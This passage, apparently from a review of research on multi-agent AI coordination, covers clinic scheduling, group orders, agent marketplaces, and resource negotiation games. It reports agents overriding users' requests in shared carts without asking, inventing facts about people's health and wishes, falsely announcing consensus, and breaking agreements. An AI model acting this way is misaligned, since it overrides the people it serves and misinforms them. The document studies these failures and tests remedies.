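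The 57% may overstate how often Opus 5 agents failed to use what they knew, because the last fact may have arrived too late for a same-day booking. By the end of the run, a single agent had all the facts in 80% of Opus 5's misses, so in more than a fifth of the misses, no agent had them all until after the agents had stopped working on the case. The assembled version is better evidence that missing information wasn't the only problem, because the patient's first call gave the agents all the facts.

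Teams that work together on a single question also have trouble using what their members know. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that agents were held back more by failing to use their expert's knowledge than by failing to identify the expert. They tended to average expert and non-expert views, especially in larger teams. Averaging also protected them against hostile members, so removing it would weaken that protection. Booking an urgent patient for later in the week looks like a similar compromise, though the clinic results can't show that it has the same cause.

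### Why messages could do harm

In some clinic scenarios, silent teams did better than peer-to-peer teams. Silent teams could still share information, because any desk can add a note to a patient's chart and all the others can see notes and bookings immediately. Another desk could learn as much from a note on Dennis Ashfold's chart about the antibiotic as from a message.

Writing a note also lets an agent keep working, whereas sending a message ends its turn. Other desks then act before the sender's next turn and may take the routine slot it had planned to use. This is probably why messages sometimes did more harm than good. But silent teams ran only five times per scenario and model, compared with 20 for most peer-to-peer teams, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

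Programmers have found shared records useful for the same purpose. *An Accidental Blackboard* describes agents that kept and updated their plans in a shared code repository as they worked. While one agent wrote a component that checked whether a plan was valid, another wrote the search that depended on it, and the agents' own plans recorded where the two had to fit together. Shared records help only if agents consult them at the right time, and the desk that took Dennis Ashfold's call at 8:00 has no obvious reason to open his chart again after 9:16.

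### Instructions that helped the clinic teams

Paliskara and colleagues then tested three sets of additional instructions. All three told agents not to close an urgent call with advice, a waitlist place or a later date until they had reread the chart and looked through the booked appointments as well as the open ones. After that, an agent had to book a slot or write down which clinician had said the patient could wait. The sets combined this with some of the following rules:

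- Look for an open slot once, then move a routine patient.
- Book the urgent caller before messaging another desk, phoning anyone or asking more questions.
- Cancel the routine appointment and book the urgent patient in a single step, so that no other desk can take the slot in between.
- If a caller says something that makes another patient urgent, book that patient yourself instead of passing the information on.

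With added instructions, joint success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. The Sonnet 5 instructions included the last rule; with the rule about looking once in its place, joint success was 82.9%. Most of the Sonnet 5 teams' failures had come from scattered facts, so it makes sense that they gained from a rule that removes a handover. Under the last rule, the desk that hears about the antibiotic books the test, and no other agent has to be told about the drug and work out that a test is needed.

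Under the rule about looking once, agents should also believe a colleague who reports no open slots. This makes sense at a clinic, because a colleague at the desk gains nothing by lying about the calendar and a second search wastes time. The advice would be riskier for agents whose users compete with each other.

The instructions fit these scenarios closely, even mentioning that relatives' records are filed under the same surname. The results show that the agents could do the work once they were told where it usually went wrong. They don't show whether the same instructions would help in a clinic with different problems. The comparison in which the teams overtook the coordinator was also unequal, because the coordinator received none of the extra instructions.

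### One request from user to checkout

In the fourth environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 users leave a shared food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip booking to their agents. In each of the 25 scenarios, one user makes an explicit request, and a run succeeds if the final order or booking honors it. In nine scenarios the request concerns safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

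Four colleagues, for example, have $92.00 for dinner. One of them, Darius, has celiac disease and can't eat gluten. According to his notes, the team shouldn't spend its budget on a certified gluten-free meal for him, because two gluten-free side dishes are a fine dinner. The sides cost $15.40, which leaves enough for the other three to have a half chicken at $25.50, salmon at $26.50 and ravioli at $24.50. The total is $91.90, so a more expensive meal for Darius would force someone else to take a cheaper one.

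Only Darius's agent can read his notes. The other agents see his two side dishes next to three full dinners and may assume that somebody forgot him. In the trip scenarios, the travelers' payments have to add up to the price of the lodging. If one traveler has asked to pay more than an even share as a gift, an agent that evens out the payments would undo it.

Darius's agent has to find the request in his notes and send it to whichever agent opened the cart, because that agent will place the order. All the agents work at the same time, and they have about 21 minutes. A direct message arrives only at the start of the recipient's next turn, which is too late if the recipient places the order during its current turn. The recipient could check its message history before ordering, but nothing requires it to.

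The request had gone to the responsible agent in 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, depending on the model. It was in that agent's context, the text a model can see when it acts, in only 47% to 67% of those runs. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't.

| Peer-to-peer teams | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-terra |
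|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in an order or booking | 87% | 95% | 86% | 98% |
| Of those, request in context when the agent ordered | 65% | 47% | 67% | 52% |
| Runs in which an agent overrode the request at least once | 72% | 74% | 65% | 77% |
| Most overriding edits in one run | 55 | 519 | 53 | 58 |

The two models that placed an order most often were also the two that most often ordered without seeing the request. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if haste were the problem. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* cites a similar mistake by agents that schedule meetings, which settled on a plan before they knew whether everyone affected was available.

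Late messages can't explain the whole gap, however. Coordinators honored the request in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5, compared with 44% and 37% for the peer-to-peer teams. Even when the request was in context, no model's teams honored it more than 68% of the time. Silent teams rarely honored it.

### Overrides and invented facts about people

Paliskara and colleagues count an override when an agent makes a change that violates a user's request and leaves that user worse off, such as removing a dish the user asked for. With every model, most runs had at least one override. By checkout, the agents had restored the request in 45% of Opus 5's runs with overrides and 36% of Sonnet 5's.

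About 97% of the edits that overrode another person's items came before any direct message from that person's agent. Most of these overrides were therefore careless, even if well meant. The agents changed other people's dinners without asking, rather than learning what those people wanted and ignoring it.

Agents also invented facts about people. In 58% of Opus 5's runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's, an agent stated as fact something about a person's preferences, health, history or wishes that was not supported by anything it had been told or had read. Opus 5 judged the runs in two passes. It first flagged unsupported claims, and after a program confirmed that each quotation was real, it looked for support that the first pass had missed. Nobody compared its verdicts with human judgments, so the rates are estimates.

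Paliskara and colleagues warn that their analysis doesn't show that overrides or invented claims cause the teams' poor results. Some of the claims came after checkout, too late to affect those results. Agents made an invented claim before checkout in 41% of Opus 5 runs and 39% of Sonnet 5 runs. A false claim about someone's health can do harm even after checkout, because other agents may store it or repeat it to their users.

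To test whether the overrides happened because agents didn't know how to behave in a shared cart, the researchers put house rules into every Claude agent's instructions. For food orders, the rules said to consult everybody, get permission before changing someone else's items, and wait to check out until everyone had something in the cart. Knowing the rules was evidently not enough to make the agents follow them. The teams honored the request more often, in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 61% with Sonnet 5, but overrides still occurred in 73% and 58% of runs, respectively. More than 90% of the overriding edits to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent. The rate of invented claims hardly changed.

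### Blocking checkout until messages are read

The researchers then tried enforcing better behavior through the ordering platform. They took 142 failed runs with Opus 5 and 186 with Sonnet 5 and repeated them from the start under different conditions. The results are the percentages of repeated runs that honored the request:

| Condition | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 45.5 | 30.3 |
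| Only a designated lead can check out | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| No checkout while the ordering agent has unread messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| Same check, plus notes on each person's items and approval by their agent | 78.9 | 72.0 |

As the first row shows, almost half of Opus 5's failures turned into successes when repeated with no remedy, so the outcome depended a good deal on chance, perhaps on which agent finished its turn first. If the failed runs had been repeated only with a remedy, these successes would have been attributed to the remedy. The percentages can't be compared with the success rates of the original runs, because they come from a selection of failures and leave out repeats in which nobody ordered.

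The unread-message check improved on plain repetition by 28 percentage points with Opus 5 and 32 with Sonnet 5. The full set of measures also required each person's agent to approve that person's part of the order, and the approval lapsed if anybody changed it. The full set scored higher still, but the two results' intervals overlap, so the added benefit is uncertain.

The check probably helps in large part by getting the request into the ordering agent's context in time, but that may not explain all of the improvement. When the researchers adjusted for whether the agent had the request in context, one version of the analysis still showed a gain from the check of 10 points for Opus 5 and 17 for Sonnet 5. The enforced pause may also give other agents time to correct the cart. The adjustment can't settle this, because the check itself affects whether a message is in context.

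Naming a lead made no appreciable difference, although leads had helped on the compute cluster. There, the lead had instructions for dividing the budget and made decisions that nobody else was making. In a group order, one agent already controls checkout. Giving that control to a designated lead changes who places the order, but it doesn't give the lead more information or a reason to wait. A lead told to collect everyone's wishes first might do better.

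Only the company that runs the cart can enforce the unread-message check. Paliskara and colleagues point out that the delivery company DoorDash already has a tool that lets several people's agents fill one group cart. The check doesn't require anyone to rank the users or read all their private notes, so it would suit friends who have nobody to put in charge. But any agent could delay the order past the restaurant's cutoff by continually sending messages. If every user's agent had to approve the order, a single inactive agent could do the same.

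## Agents that trade for people who have said little about what they want

On the compute cluster, agents could infer how much a job mattered from its deadline, and in the group orders someone had written down each special request. Users often tell an agent much less. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example "Buy me new shoes", which leaves out the size, the budget and when the user needs them. An agent that took the words literally could buy a pair that doesn't fit.

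An agent that bargains also needs to know its user's trade-offs, such as how much money would make up for a week's delay or whether another color is acceptable at a lower price. Without knowing these, it can't tell which concessions to make.

Suppose a pair of running shoes is worth $150 to a user. A shop sells it for $120 with two-day delivery, which would leave the user $30 better off. The shop's agent offers a price of $90 if delivery can take ten days, because slow shipping saves the shop $40. The user's agent assumes that the delay would make the shoes worth about $8 less to the user. If so, the user's gain would rise to $52 and the shop would make $10 more, so the agent accepts. But the user wants the shoes for a race on Saturday, and after the race they are worth only $80. The agent got the size, model and budget right, but because it guessed wrong about the urgency, the user loses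 $10 instead of gaining $30.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how well agents trade real goods for people they know little about. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a budget of $100. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers became the instructions for their agent.

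The agents traded for a week on Slack, a workplace chat service. They took turns in random order to list items, make offers and close deals. The employees couldn't intervene, and the agents never asked them to approve anything.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and the employees didn't learn which one until they had rated the results of all four. More than 500 items were listed in that market, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

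People did better with the stronger model. In the mixed markets, Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. When each model sold the same item in one of the two mixed markets, Opus got $3.64 more for it on average. Across all four markets, Opus buyers paid $2.45 less for the same item. These are large differences for goods with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

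The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models, giving Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out that users noticed a modest difference. Still, users who don't know what a better agent would have achieved can't judge a price by how fair it feels.

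Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had stated in the interview. An agent's knowledge of its user's prices therefore seems to have mattered more than how it bargained.

The interviews also left gaps in what the agents knew about their users. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he no longer needed a snowboard. Another agent, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented a story about moving into a new home.

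Project Deal shows that, after a short interview, agents can find trades people are content with. It can't show how many better trades the agents missed, because it compares the models with each other and not with the best possible set of trades. The participants were also volunteers from one company who traded with colleagues using money the company gave them. Agents that face professional sellers may need to know much more about their users' limits.

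### A market with known preferences

To measure missed value, researchers need to know what each customer wants. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market with preferences they set themselves. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might ask for a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant is given the average price of the items but has to ask the businesses about their own prices and amenities.

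The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of the requested items, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $11 on average, a full match at $9 gives a gain of $13, while a restaurant without live music gives a loss of $9. Customers in this market have no trade-offs except price, so the assistants never have to guess whether somebody would give up the music for a cheaper meal.

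Even so, the assistants often chose badly. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain when the researchers gave them the three best matches, but results were worse when assistants had to write their own search queries and go through lists of ten businesses at a time. Customers' total gain also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, though GPT-5 used only minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

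Assistants also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This habit doesn't hurt customers when all the offers are equally good, so the rates alone don't measure the harm. But it means a business can gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its price. The habit is probably more harmful when users have said little about what they want, because people often discover what they care about by comparing offers.

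There is no clear evidence that newer models avoid these problems. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, reports a strong bias toward options that come first. *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to pass a test for order effects before treating the model's choices as evidence of its preferences. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents act in their users' interests when they schedule meetings and negotiate purchases. It reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly every task but often got their users much less than they could have. These tests differ from the marketplace, so they can't show whether the bias toward first offers has shrunk.

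### One agent for people with unequal authority

An agent that serves several people has to learn what each one wants and decide whose wishes come first. Yang and colleagues test these abilities separately in Muses-Bench. In one task, a chief executive might tell the agent to halt work on a new model while an engineer tells it to continue. Each user has an authority level from 1 to 10, and the agent should follow the user with more authority and the company's overall goals.

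Leading models are now good at choosing which instructions to follow. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes accepting the wrong instructions and refusing the right ones. They were worse at carrying out the instructions when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones.

Rank is a poor guide to how much something matters to a person. A chief executive may care only slightly about when a meeting happens, while an intern may have only one time free. Yang and colleagues fix the priorities in advance, so their benchmark tests whether agents can apply a rule about whose wishes count, not whether they can find a good compromise. They also warn that they chose a fixed hierarchy for the test and don't recommend it for real organizations.

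In the meeting task, authority plays no part. The agent has to find a time that suits every required participant, and participants may not mention all their constraints at first. The best score has risen from 64.8% since the first version of the benchmark:

| Model | Meetings arranged successfully |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.5% |
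| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.9% |

Missing information explains only some of the failures. GLM-5.3, the best model, succeeded in 75.0% of cases when participants disclosed only part of their information and in 85.2% when they disclosed everything. Weaker models often settled on a time before asking who was free, and in one case Llama 3 70B announced a consensus although a participant had explicitly said the time was impossible. A language model played the participants, and the scores depend on which model plays them, so the ranking may not hold for real colleagues, who answer late or change their minds.

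### What disclosure buys and what it costs

An agent that knows its user's preferences must decide how much to tell the other agents. Zou and colleagues measured this trade-off in CalBench, where five agents each keep a private calendar with 16 slots. Together they have to schedule five meetings, one after another, each with three participants. To make room for a meeting, an agent may have to move an errand, which carries a penalty of 1, 2 or 3 for its user. The best schedule moves the errands with low penalties, but no agent can see which of the others' errands those are.

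Besides language models, the researchers ran simple programs that follow fixed rules about what to reveal. These are the programs' results when errands differ in cost. Excess cost is the cost above the best schedule for the meetings that took place. The leakage score adds up how far other agents' beliefs about each slot move away from 50–50.

| What the program reveals | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Leakage |
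|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of every slot, to the organizer | 100% | 0.32 | 12.40 |
| Scores for a wide choice of slots | 99.1% | 0.46 | 23.55 |
| Only whether a proposed slot is possible | 63.1% | 3.64 | 0.08 |
| As little as possible, with few slots on offer | 48.9% | 2.08 | 0.00 |

The two programs that revealed almost nothing failed to schedule a third or more of the meetings, and the ones they did schedule disrupted people's days more. However, the program in the second row leaked almost twice as much information as the one in the first and did slightly worse. Programs used the information more efficiently when they told one organizer how disruptive each slot would be, and the organizer then picked the least disruptive slot for everybody.

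The pattern is less regular among language models. GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little, but it had by far the highest excess cost and shared the burden least evenly. It mentioned its own costs or constraints at a rate of only 6.3%, compared with 29.2% for the other models. The instructions may explain part of this, since they told all the agents not to share their exact costs and to describe difficulty only in general terms. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the lowest excess cost and the most even burden. But it was also among the models that scheduled the fewest meetings, and excess cost does not include meetings that never took place.

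An agent can often say how much trouble a change would cause without giving the reason. One calendar entry in CalBench is an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. The other agents need to know only that it's hard to move. Zou and colleagues saw no agent give away private reasons of this kind in the main tests. However, CalBench assumes that agents tell the truth. In a market, a seller who learns that a buyer urgently needs something can raise the price. How much an agent can safely reveal therefore depends on who receives the information.

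### Asking the user

The most direct remedy is for the agent to ask people what they want. GLM-5.3's ten-point gain from full disclosure suggests how much complete answers can help, though it doesn't measure the effect of better questions. *ORG-AGENT* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that divides a task into steps and works out how they depend on each other. If a decision needs information that only a user has, the agent asks for it first. The paper reports good results on Muses-Bench, but the method also changes how the agent plans and remembers, so the questions may explain only part of those results.

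Each question takes up a user's time, and most questions an agent could ask aren't worth it. In the shoe example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its user needs the shoes by Saturday. If the agent doesn't ask, slow delivery is the better choice. Asking would save the user $40 in the one case out of five where that choice is wrong, so the question is worth $8. If the chance were only 2%, the question would be worth 80 cents, which is less than many people would pay to avoid the interruption. A question about color would be worth nothing if no answer could change what the agent buys.

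Asking everything at the start spreads the interview time over many deals. The Project Deal interviews took less than 12 hours in total for 69 people, or under four minutes for each of the 186 deals. But an interviewer has to guess which questions will matter, and few would think to ask somebody who likes snowboarding whether he already owns a particular snowboard.

### Learning from past choices

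An agent that remembers its user's past choices can ask fewer questions and take up almost none of the user's time. But this requires a lasting record of private information, and there is little evidence that agents can use such a record well. Zhuang and colleagues tested several memory and search methods on GroupMemBench, a set of 745 questions about past conversations among several people. With GPT-4o-mini, a memory system called Hindsight answered 39% of the questions correctly, and a standard keyword search answered 38%. On questions about information that had since changed, Hindsight scored 10% and keyword search 16%. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, and recalling facts from a group's conversations isn't the same as learning one person's tastes. But an agent that can't tell an old statement from a current one will also have trouble with a user whose budget or shoe size has changed.

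Past choices can mislead even an agent with a perfect memory. A record of the first purchase would have confirmed that the owner liked that model of snowboard, and might have made the second purchase more likely. The record is even less reliable when the agent made the earlier choices itself. If it always took the first offer, its history reflects which sellers reply quickly, and an agent that learns from that history may mistake this for its user's taste. Users may not complain enough to correct the error, since people in Project Deal rated the weaker model's deals as fair as the stronger model's.

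### Returning to the user before an irreversible step

An agent can also negotiate on its own and ask for approval only before it pays or makes a binding promise. Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of high-stakes purchases, and Anthropic notes that the lack of any approval step in Project Deal doesn't reflect how it thinks companies should deploy agents. Neither experiment included an approval step, so the argument for one is based on the kinds of errors it would catch. For example, the snowboard's owner could have stopped the second purchase at a glance.

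Approving deals takes users little time when there are few deals. If both users had approved each of the 186 deals, each person would have answered between five and six requests on average. At a minute per request, that would have taken less time than the interview. The delay may be a bigger problem than the time users spend, because another buyer can take the item while an agent waits for its user. If agents share a compute budget, waiting also uses up tokens.

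User approval works well for facts the user knows, such as what is already in the garage, but less well for prices. Somebody who considers $38 fair for a broken bike will approve the sale without knowing that a better agent could have got $65. Seeing two or three competing offers would help, but the agent would have to keep looking after the first offer, and the user would need longer to compare them.

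Approval also becomes slower when a deal needs several people's consent. If each of four users has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, all four will do so only 66% of the time, assuming their delays are unrelated. With eight users the figure is 43%. Agents that share a booking therefore need to agree beforehand on what to do if somebody doesn't answer, but the users may not have said whether silence counts as a yes.

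## Two agents negotiating over shared resources for private projects

Agents can miss good deals even when each knows exactly what it needs. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tests this with a game in which two agents buy from a shared stock of resources. Each agent has a precise list of what its projects require and earn, so it never has to guess what a user wants.

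A second paper, *When Plans Collide*, describes the same game in almost the same words, and its abstract gives no figures. The schedule of *Planning in The Era of Language Models (LM4Plan)*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists a contribution by the same three researchers. The two papers very probably report the same experiments, so neither is independent evidence for the other. *When Plans Collide* adds an explanation of the failures from the philosophy of joint action.

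### The rules and the best joint plan

A game has four rounds. In each round the stock holds 10 units of wood at $1, 10 of stone at $1.50 and 6 of gold at $3. Each agent has $18 and may buy at most two of the three resources. Nothing carries over to the next round, and unspent money is worth nothing. Each agent has three projects, each of which turns a fixed bundle of resources into points and can run more than once.

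Before buying, each agent can send the other up to five messages. The messages are free and non-binding, which game theorists call cheap talk. Each agent then submits its purchase without seeing the other's. If the two purchases together exceed the stock of any resource, the round is overdrawn and both agents get zero points. Otherwise, each earns the points from its own projects. Afterwards, each agent sees what the other bought, but not what the other earned. At the start, neither agent knows the other's projects or whether their goals conflict. Each has instructions to maximize its own points over all the rounds.

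The best joint plan is the pair of purchases with the highest total points in a round. To measure conflict, the researchers divided that total by the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole stock to itself. A ratio of 1 means both agents can earn their maximum in the same round. At 0.5, one agent's best result leaves almost nothing for the other. A program adjusted random projects until the ratio was close to 0.5, 0.8 or 1 and neither agent had an advantage.

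In one of the scenarios with strong conflict, the agents have these projects:

| Agent | Resources for one run | Points per run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 stone | 9 |
| A | 3 stone, 2 gold | 4 |
| A | 1 wood, 2 gold | 1 |
| B | 3 gold | 1 |
| B | 3 stone, 1 wood | 9 |
| B | 2 stone | 4 |

Both agents want the stone. Either could use all of it to run its nine-point project three times for 27 points. The other could then earn only 2 points from gold, so the best total is 29 and the ratio is 29/54, or 0.54.

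| Stone for A and B | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 and 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 6 and 4 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 9 and none | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| None and 9 | 2 | 27 | 29 |

If the agents split the stone evenly in all four rounds, A earns 36 points and B earns 52. If they take turns getting nine stone, each earns 58. Taking turns leaves both better off, with each agent accepting less stone in some rounds in return for more in others.

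Turn-taking needs little trust in this scenario, even though one agent has to give way first. When one agent buys nine stone, trying to take more than the one unit left would overdraw the round, so the most the other can earn is the 2 points from gold. The even split is just as stable, because when one agent buys five stone, no purchase earns the other more than taking the remaining five. To move from the even split to turn-taking, both agents have to change their purchases in the same round, and they need to talk to arrange that.

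In one recorded conversation, from the last round of a game, agent A asked for six stone and offered B four. B asked for the reverse, explaining that six stone would let it run a project twice for 18 points. A then proposed five each, and B accepted. But A could run its best project only once with either four or five stone, so the compromise left B with five fewer points and gained A nothing.

Language models have long tended to propose even splits like these. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024), a small model, Mistral 7B, offered to divide balls and hats evenly although each ball was worth three times as much to it as a hat. In the game of Yao and colleagues, agents requested identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and they missed the best joint plan in about half of those rounds. Agents missed the best plan in nearly half of all rounds, so even splits can account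 for only about one miss in eight. Turn-taking was rarer. When the projects stayed the same throughout, the agent with the higher score changed every round in only 2.2% of games. That figure includes games with compatible goals, where agents don't need to take turns.

### Bratman's three stages

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that people can act together largely because they have the planning capacity that lets one person organize their actions over time. Roughly, two people share an intention if each intends that they do something together through both their intentions, and if their individual plans fit together. They may have different reasons for taking part. *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) describes the central idea as interconnected planning, in which each person's plan accounts for the other's plans as well as goals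 and surroundings.

*When Plans Collide* derives three stages from this account and names a typical failure at each:

- **Learning what the partner needs.** In the example, B would have to find out that A uses stone in threes, so that a fourth or fifth unit is useless to it. The agents often disclose too little for this.
- **Agreeing on one joint plan.** The agents might decide that A gets the stone in this round and B in the next. Instead, they often fix on a proposal made before either knew much, or each makes a plan of its own.
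- **Carrying out one's part.** When B's turn comes, A has to leave the stone alone. Agents sometimes agree to a plan and then buy something else.

All three stages depend on common ground, the information that both sides know they share. If A knows B's projects but B doesn't know that A knows them, B can't tell whether an offer of four stone takes its needs into account. Yao and colleagues show that the game needs at least three messages. One agent describes its projects, the other proposes a split, and the first checks the split and confirms it. The confirmation matters even if the agents' goals are fully compatible, because there may be several good plans, and agents that follow different ones can overdraw the stock.

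Failures at the last stage can look like cheating. In one game, an agent running on Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed to take six stone and leave four. Its partner, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed and bought four. The Qwen agent then bought all ten, reasoning that its partner could still get some stone. Both got zero, whereas the Qwen agent would have earned 18 points by keeping to its own proposal, so its move was a mistake rather than a profitable betrayal. An agent can't gain by taking more than its agreed share of a resource when the agreement uses up the stock and the other side keeps to it. However, some agreements leave resources unclaimed, and Yao and colleagues accept that they haven't fully separated misunderstandings from deliberate defection.

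Language models labelled what happened in each round, and they agreed moderately with human annotators on most labels in a sample of 40 rounds. By these labels, agents abandoned agreements in 7% of the rounds that reached the best plan and 42% of the overdrawn rounds. Agents volunteered details about their projects about as often in rounds that reached the best plan (53%) as in rounds that fell short without an overdraw (60%). Sharing these details evidently doesn't ensure that the pair uses them well.

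The comparison with Bratman is imperfect because his account starts with people who intend to do something together, while each of these agents was told to maximize its own points. The three stages describe what a good joint plan requires, but the agents weren't instructed to aim for one.

### What the controls rule out

The main experiment had 720 games and 2,880 rounds. It covered every pairing of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, including each model with itself. In half the games, one agent lost its memory after every round. In half the games, both agents received new projects each round.

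To rule out poor arithmetic as an explanation for poor results, the researchers gave each model both agents' projects and kept only the scenarios that every model solved alone on its first attempt. Every model could therefore find the best plan in each remaining scenario, but might not find it every time, since a model that solves a problem on seven attempts out of ten will often pass a single test.

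In another control, the agents had to buy without exchanging messages. The table compares this no-talk condition with free talk for pairs of the same model. The no-talk condition had far fewer games, with 32 rounds for each combination of model, conflict level and memory condition.

| Conflict ratio | Share of best total, no talk | Share of best total, free talk | Rounds not overdrawn, no talk | Rounds not overdrawn, free talk |
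|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 (compatible goals) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Free talk also raised the share of rounds that reached the best plan, from 7.5% to 33.0% under strong conflict and from 39.7% to 70.2% with compatible goals, so the agents did better by exchanging messages than by guessing. By contrast, the self-interested agents in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), which had to learn a language from scratch, made little use of cheap talk, as theory predicts for parties whose interests diverge. In the newer game, the agents disagree about who gets the stone, but neither wants an overdraw, so each has a reason to be honest about what it will buy and to believe what the other says.

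Talk still left more than a third of the possible points unclaimed under strong conflict. The agents might simply have failed to learn enough about each other's goals, so in 120 further games the researchers put both agents' full project lists into both agents' instructions. They used one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini:

| Result | Projects private | Projects disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of best total | 79.6% | 85.3% |
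| Overdrawn rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds that reached the best plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with an even split that missed the best plan | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Improvable plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with incompatible beliefs about the task | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Disclosure recovered a little over a quarter of the missing points, so ignorance of the other side's projects can't be the whole explanation, at least for this pairing. Yao and colleagues call the test conservative because they consider this the weakest pairing of different models under strong conflict. But Qwen 3.5 Flash with Sonnet 4.5 did worse under that condition, reaching 63.8% of the best total compared with 74.0% for the pairing they chose. The effect of disclosure might be larger or smaller for other pairs.

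### Why disclosure didn't close the gap

An even split saves agents from having to find out what each of them needs. When both project lists are visible, agents already know this and can see, for example, that a fifth unit of stone would be wasted. This is probably why poor even splits almost disappeared.

But agents that know each other's projects still have to decide who gets the stone first. Knowing the projects also doesn't prompt them to revisit a plan that works well enough, or to check a purchase against what they promised. When the lists were disclosed, agents agreed on a plan early and repeated it when they could have improved it, twice as often as they did without disclosure. They abandoned agreements about as often in both cases. Yao and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is in forming a joint plan, keeping commitments and acting on them.

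The information may not have become common ground either. Agents still told each other about their projects in 61% of the rounds in which both already had the lists, perhaps because they didn't realize that their partner had the lists too.

Some of the remaining gap may come from agents reasonably serving their own users rather than from a failure to coordinate. In the stone example, the best plan for a single round leaves one agent with 2 points. A 6–4 split gives that agent 9 points and still achieves 93% of the best total, so the agent has good reason to prefer the split unless it can count on its turn to benefit in a later round. It can't count on that if its partner forgets everything after each round. The results under strong conflict fit this explanation. When both agents kept their memories, disclosure raised their share of the best total from 78.1% to 89.0%, but only 23.8% of the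 rounds with disclosure reached the best plan.

Failure is harder to excuse when the agents' goals are compatible, because the best plan then gives both agents practically everything they could have earned alone. With disclosure, the share of rounds that reached this plan fell from 69.4% to 64.4%. A drop that small could be chance, but disclosure clearly didn't produce a large improvement.

### Remedies tested and untested

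Besides disclosing the projects themselves, the researchers tested two instructions to the agents. In 20 games under strong conflict between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5, an instruction to share project details first reduced overdrawn rounds from 28.7% to 17.5% and increased rounds with the best plan from 20.7% to 28.8%. An instruction to reason about the other side's goals reduced rounds with the best plan to 16.3%. Yao and colleagues suspect that the extra deliberation distracted agents from carrying out their plans. With so few games, either change in rounds with the best plan could be due to chance.

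In another small test of 12 games, both agents also saw each other's reward function. They reached the best plan in 64.6% of rounds, the highest rate in any of the disclosure tests. Agents may therefore need to know what their partner is trying to maximize as well as which resources it needs.

The paper also proposes remedies that it doesn't test:

- fixed procedures for confirming what both sides have understood;
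- aids that keep an agent's promises in view when it makes its final purchase;
- lasting records of a partner's behavior, or summaries of earlier rounds;
- training on recorded games.

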